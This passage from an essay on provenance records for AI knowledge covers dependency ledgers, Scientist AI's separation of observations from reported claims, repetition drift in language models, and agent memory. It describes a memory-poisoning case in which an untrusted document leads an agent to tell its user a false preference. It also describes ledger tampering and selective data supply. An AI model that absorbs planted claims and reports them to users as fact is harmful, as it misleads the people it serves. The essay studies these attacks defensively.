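If Val withdraws s, all three damaged records still support "cat, red", and the entry stays in the table. Small error rates do disproportionate harm because most conclusions need several links. If a sentence depends on four links and each has a 5% chance of being missing, at least one is missing 19% of the time. A false link that looks like an alternative source of support makes a conclusion less likely to be removed when evidence is withdrawn. This may be more surprising, since one might expect extra links to have the opposite effect.

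The ledger does not reveal such errors. In a further test, Kumar and colleagues left out 40% of the true dependencies and then withdrew the evidence. The ledger showed no problem, although about 41% of the affected claims remained in place without support.

All of these data are synthetic. A program generated the claims and links, and the mix of claim types was arbitrary, so the percentages are a poor guide to real research. The direction of the effects is more informative. Kumar and colleagues also replayed 13 real corrections to scientific software, one of which changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206. The ledger withdrew and later restored the right claim in all 13 cases, but the developers had entered the links themselves.

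The ledger depends on people or models to declare what supports each conclusion, whereas a database engine records the dependencies as it applies the rules. ProvSQL, for example, automatically records that Zack's rule used Val's notebook. This is an advantage of provenance where conclusions come from explicit rules. Elsewhere, an auditor can test a sample of the record by withdrawing a source, running the system again, and checking whether the conclusions change as the record implies. The test takes little compute for a question-answering system that reads a few documents, but much more for knowledge stored in a model's weights, because withdrawing a source then means retraining the model.

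### Who said it and who repeated it

The 2026 version of Scientist AI deals with the third premise before training begins, in a step called *epistemic contextualization* that sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, along with the source, venue and date. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by the system's developer, LawZero, contested claims enter the dataset only as facts about who said what.

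For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025. The claim itself is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor estimates the probability that it is true from all the evidence.

In Zack's example, this changes what the token p stands for. It is now certain that Sue wrote "cat, mouse", but still open whether cats eat mice. If Sue later withdraws the note, she still wrote it, and her withdrawal is new evidence. An auditor can then ask separately whether Sue said it and whether she was right, which the original notebook did not distinguish.

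The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and the line between the two kinds is harder to draw than the definition suggests. One of its examples of a factual record is that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is a conclusion from a great many measurements and not itself a measurement. Somebody has to decide which well-established conclusions qualify, and a mistake would let a false claim into the dataset as an observation. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues treat ordinary sources as communication acts by default. They also don't want to start from a pretrained language model, whose weights already contain a huge amount of unlabeled text. (The short-term plan of 2025, which was to fine-tune an existing model as a safety check on other systems, would not have this advantage.)

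Labels for sources don't yet show whether two sources are independent. Suppose somebody has checked eight of Val's color notes and found seven of them right. Val now reports that the mice in the barn are red, which Zack had considered as likely as not. Under the model in Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Val's report raises the probability to 0.8. What two further reports add depends on where they come from:

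| Three reports that the mice are red | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Val's observation and two people repeating it | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| three separate observations by Val | 30 to 1 | 0.97 |
| observations by three people, each as reliable as Val | 64 to 1 | 0.98 |

The middle row is lower than the last because any fault in Val's eyesight affects all three of Val's observations. Language models have trouble with the first row. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to estimate such probabilities, then showed them the same observation relayed eight times. The estimates moved by about 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds, enough to turn 50% into 73%, although there was no new evidence. A second training method, which also penalized the models for changing their estimates after a repetition, reduced this drift by 91% and 89%. The models' responses to new observations also became more accurate,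 so they had not simply learned to ignore everything.

The prompts in these tests stated which report came from which. Huang and colleagues treat finding such links as a separate problem, which may be the harder one on the internet. Two newspapers that rewrite the same press release without mentioning it look like independent sources in any record. Still, the experiment is encouraging for provenance because it shows that even small models can learn to use the links when they are given.

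The same problem arises in AI agents that keep a memory between conversations. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted document containing the claim that the agent's user prefers to make data public. The agent condenses this into a profile of the user. In a later conversation, it finds the profile and tells the user that they asked for the data to be public. Each round of summarizing can make such a claim look better supported.

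He and Yu's remedy is to store a type with every item in memory. An item may be an observed event, a report by a named person, something derived from other items, or an unverified guess. Nothing derived from an unverified item can become an observed event or a named person's report. Two items count as independent only if they share no original sources. In 24 test cases that He and Yu wrote by hand, this system let none of 19 unsafe statements through unqualified and kept all 5 supported ones. A rule that used only source labels let 18 of the 19 through. The cases used structured data, so they didn't test whether a language model would assign the right types.

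*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or repairing it after an error.

### Tampering and selective evidence

An attacker could mislead an auditor by altering the record. The research ledger makes this difficult by storing a hash of its previous state with each change, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes after it. Kumar and colleagues damaged ledgers 250 times in five ways, such as editing an entry or cutting off the end of the log. The check caught all 250 and raised no false alarms on 25 untouched ledgers. An attacker who can write to the whole ledger could still recompute every hash. Depositing a signed copy of the latest hash with an outside party would expose that, unless the attacker also controls the outside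 party.

Hashes protect a record only after somebody has made it. An attacker who chooses what goes into the dataset doesn't need to falsify anything. If a rat catcher gives Zack every true report of cats eating mice and leaves out the true reports about rats, each source will pass inspection and the conclusion will still be skewed. Records of absences help if an auditor knows which reports should exist, but usually nobody knows this.

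The 2026 paper on Scientist AI excludes such attacks from its analysis and assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues believe that this kind of selection would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Their formal model also includes a variable for which statement the data collectors picked at each step, so the Predictor could in principle reason about why it received these data and not others, if it had evidence about the collectors. An auditor should therefore want a source label to record who supplied the document to the developers as well as who wrote it.

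### Accurate records of false statements

A record can be complete and unaltered and still support a false conclusion. The research ledger can check that a file is unchanged, that the program ran successfully, and that the reported number follows from the file, but a badly designed experiment can pass all three checks. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, makes the same point about MATRIX, a system that records the authority and evidence behind the actions of office agents. If a model wrongly decides that a policy applies, MATRIX will preserve the mistake. The general rule, as stated by He and Yu, is that an authenticated or well-supported claim may be false and an unsupported one may be true.

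This objection rules out treating provenance as proof, but the record is still useful. When a source turns out to be wrong or out of date, the record saves effort by showing which conclusions relied on it. After a policy change in one of Salas's tests, MATRIX brought the work up to date by repeating 3 tasks, while starting over would have achieved the same by repeating 18.

This benefit begins only when somebody discovers that the witness lied, so it depends on the last two premises.

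The fourth premise holds for explicit records but not for knowledge in a model's weights, where an auditor must choose between retraining the model and trusting an estimate. Most of the storage and query overhead measured for databases is tolerable. The research ledger needed only 0.2 seconds to find what a correction affected among 100,000 groups of claims, evidence and decisions. The whole revision took 65 seconds because the program rewrote its entire state, which can be fixed.

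There is hardly any evidence about the fifth premise. Kumar and colleagues remark that provenance makes a claim easier to trace but not easier to judge. Nobody has yet used their ledger for a real audit. They have designed a study in which 15 to 30 people would look for faulty evidence in four research projects, two with the ledger and two without. The study has not been run, so we don't yet know whether such a record helps people find errors.

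Automatic rules could do part of the judging, but they may not work outside the setting they were written for. Salas wrote a rule that blocks a decision when a required kind of document is missing. In a first trial on case files from a different setting, the rule blocked every file, including the complete ones.

Scientist AI could instead estimate each source's reliability from its author, venue and date, which no team of people could do for a dataset of that size. The overseers would then rely on conclusions from the system they are auditing. They can reduce this dependence by checking a random sample of sources against the world and comparing the results with the system's estimates. For Val's notebook, that would mean catching a few of the mice and looking at them in daylight.
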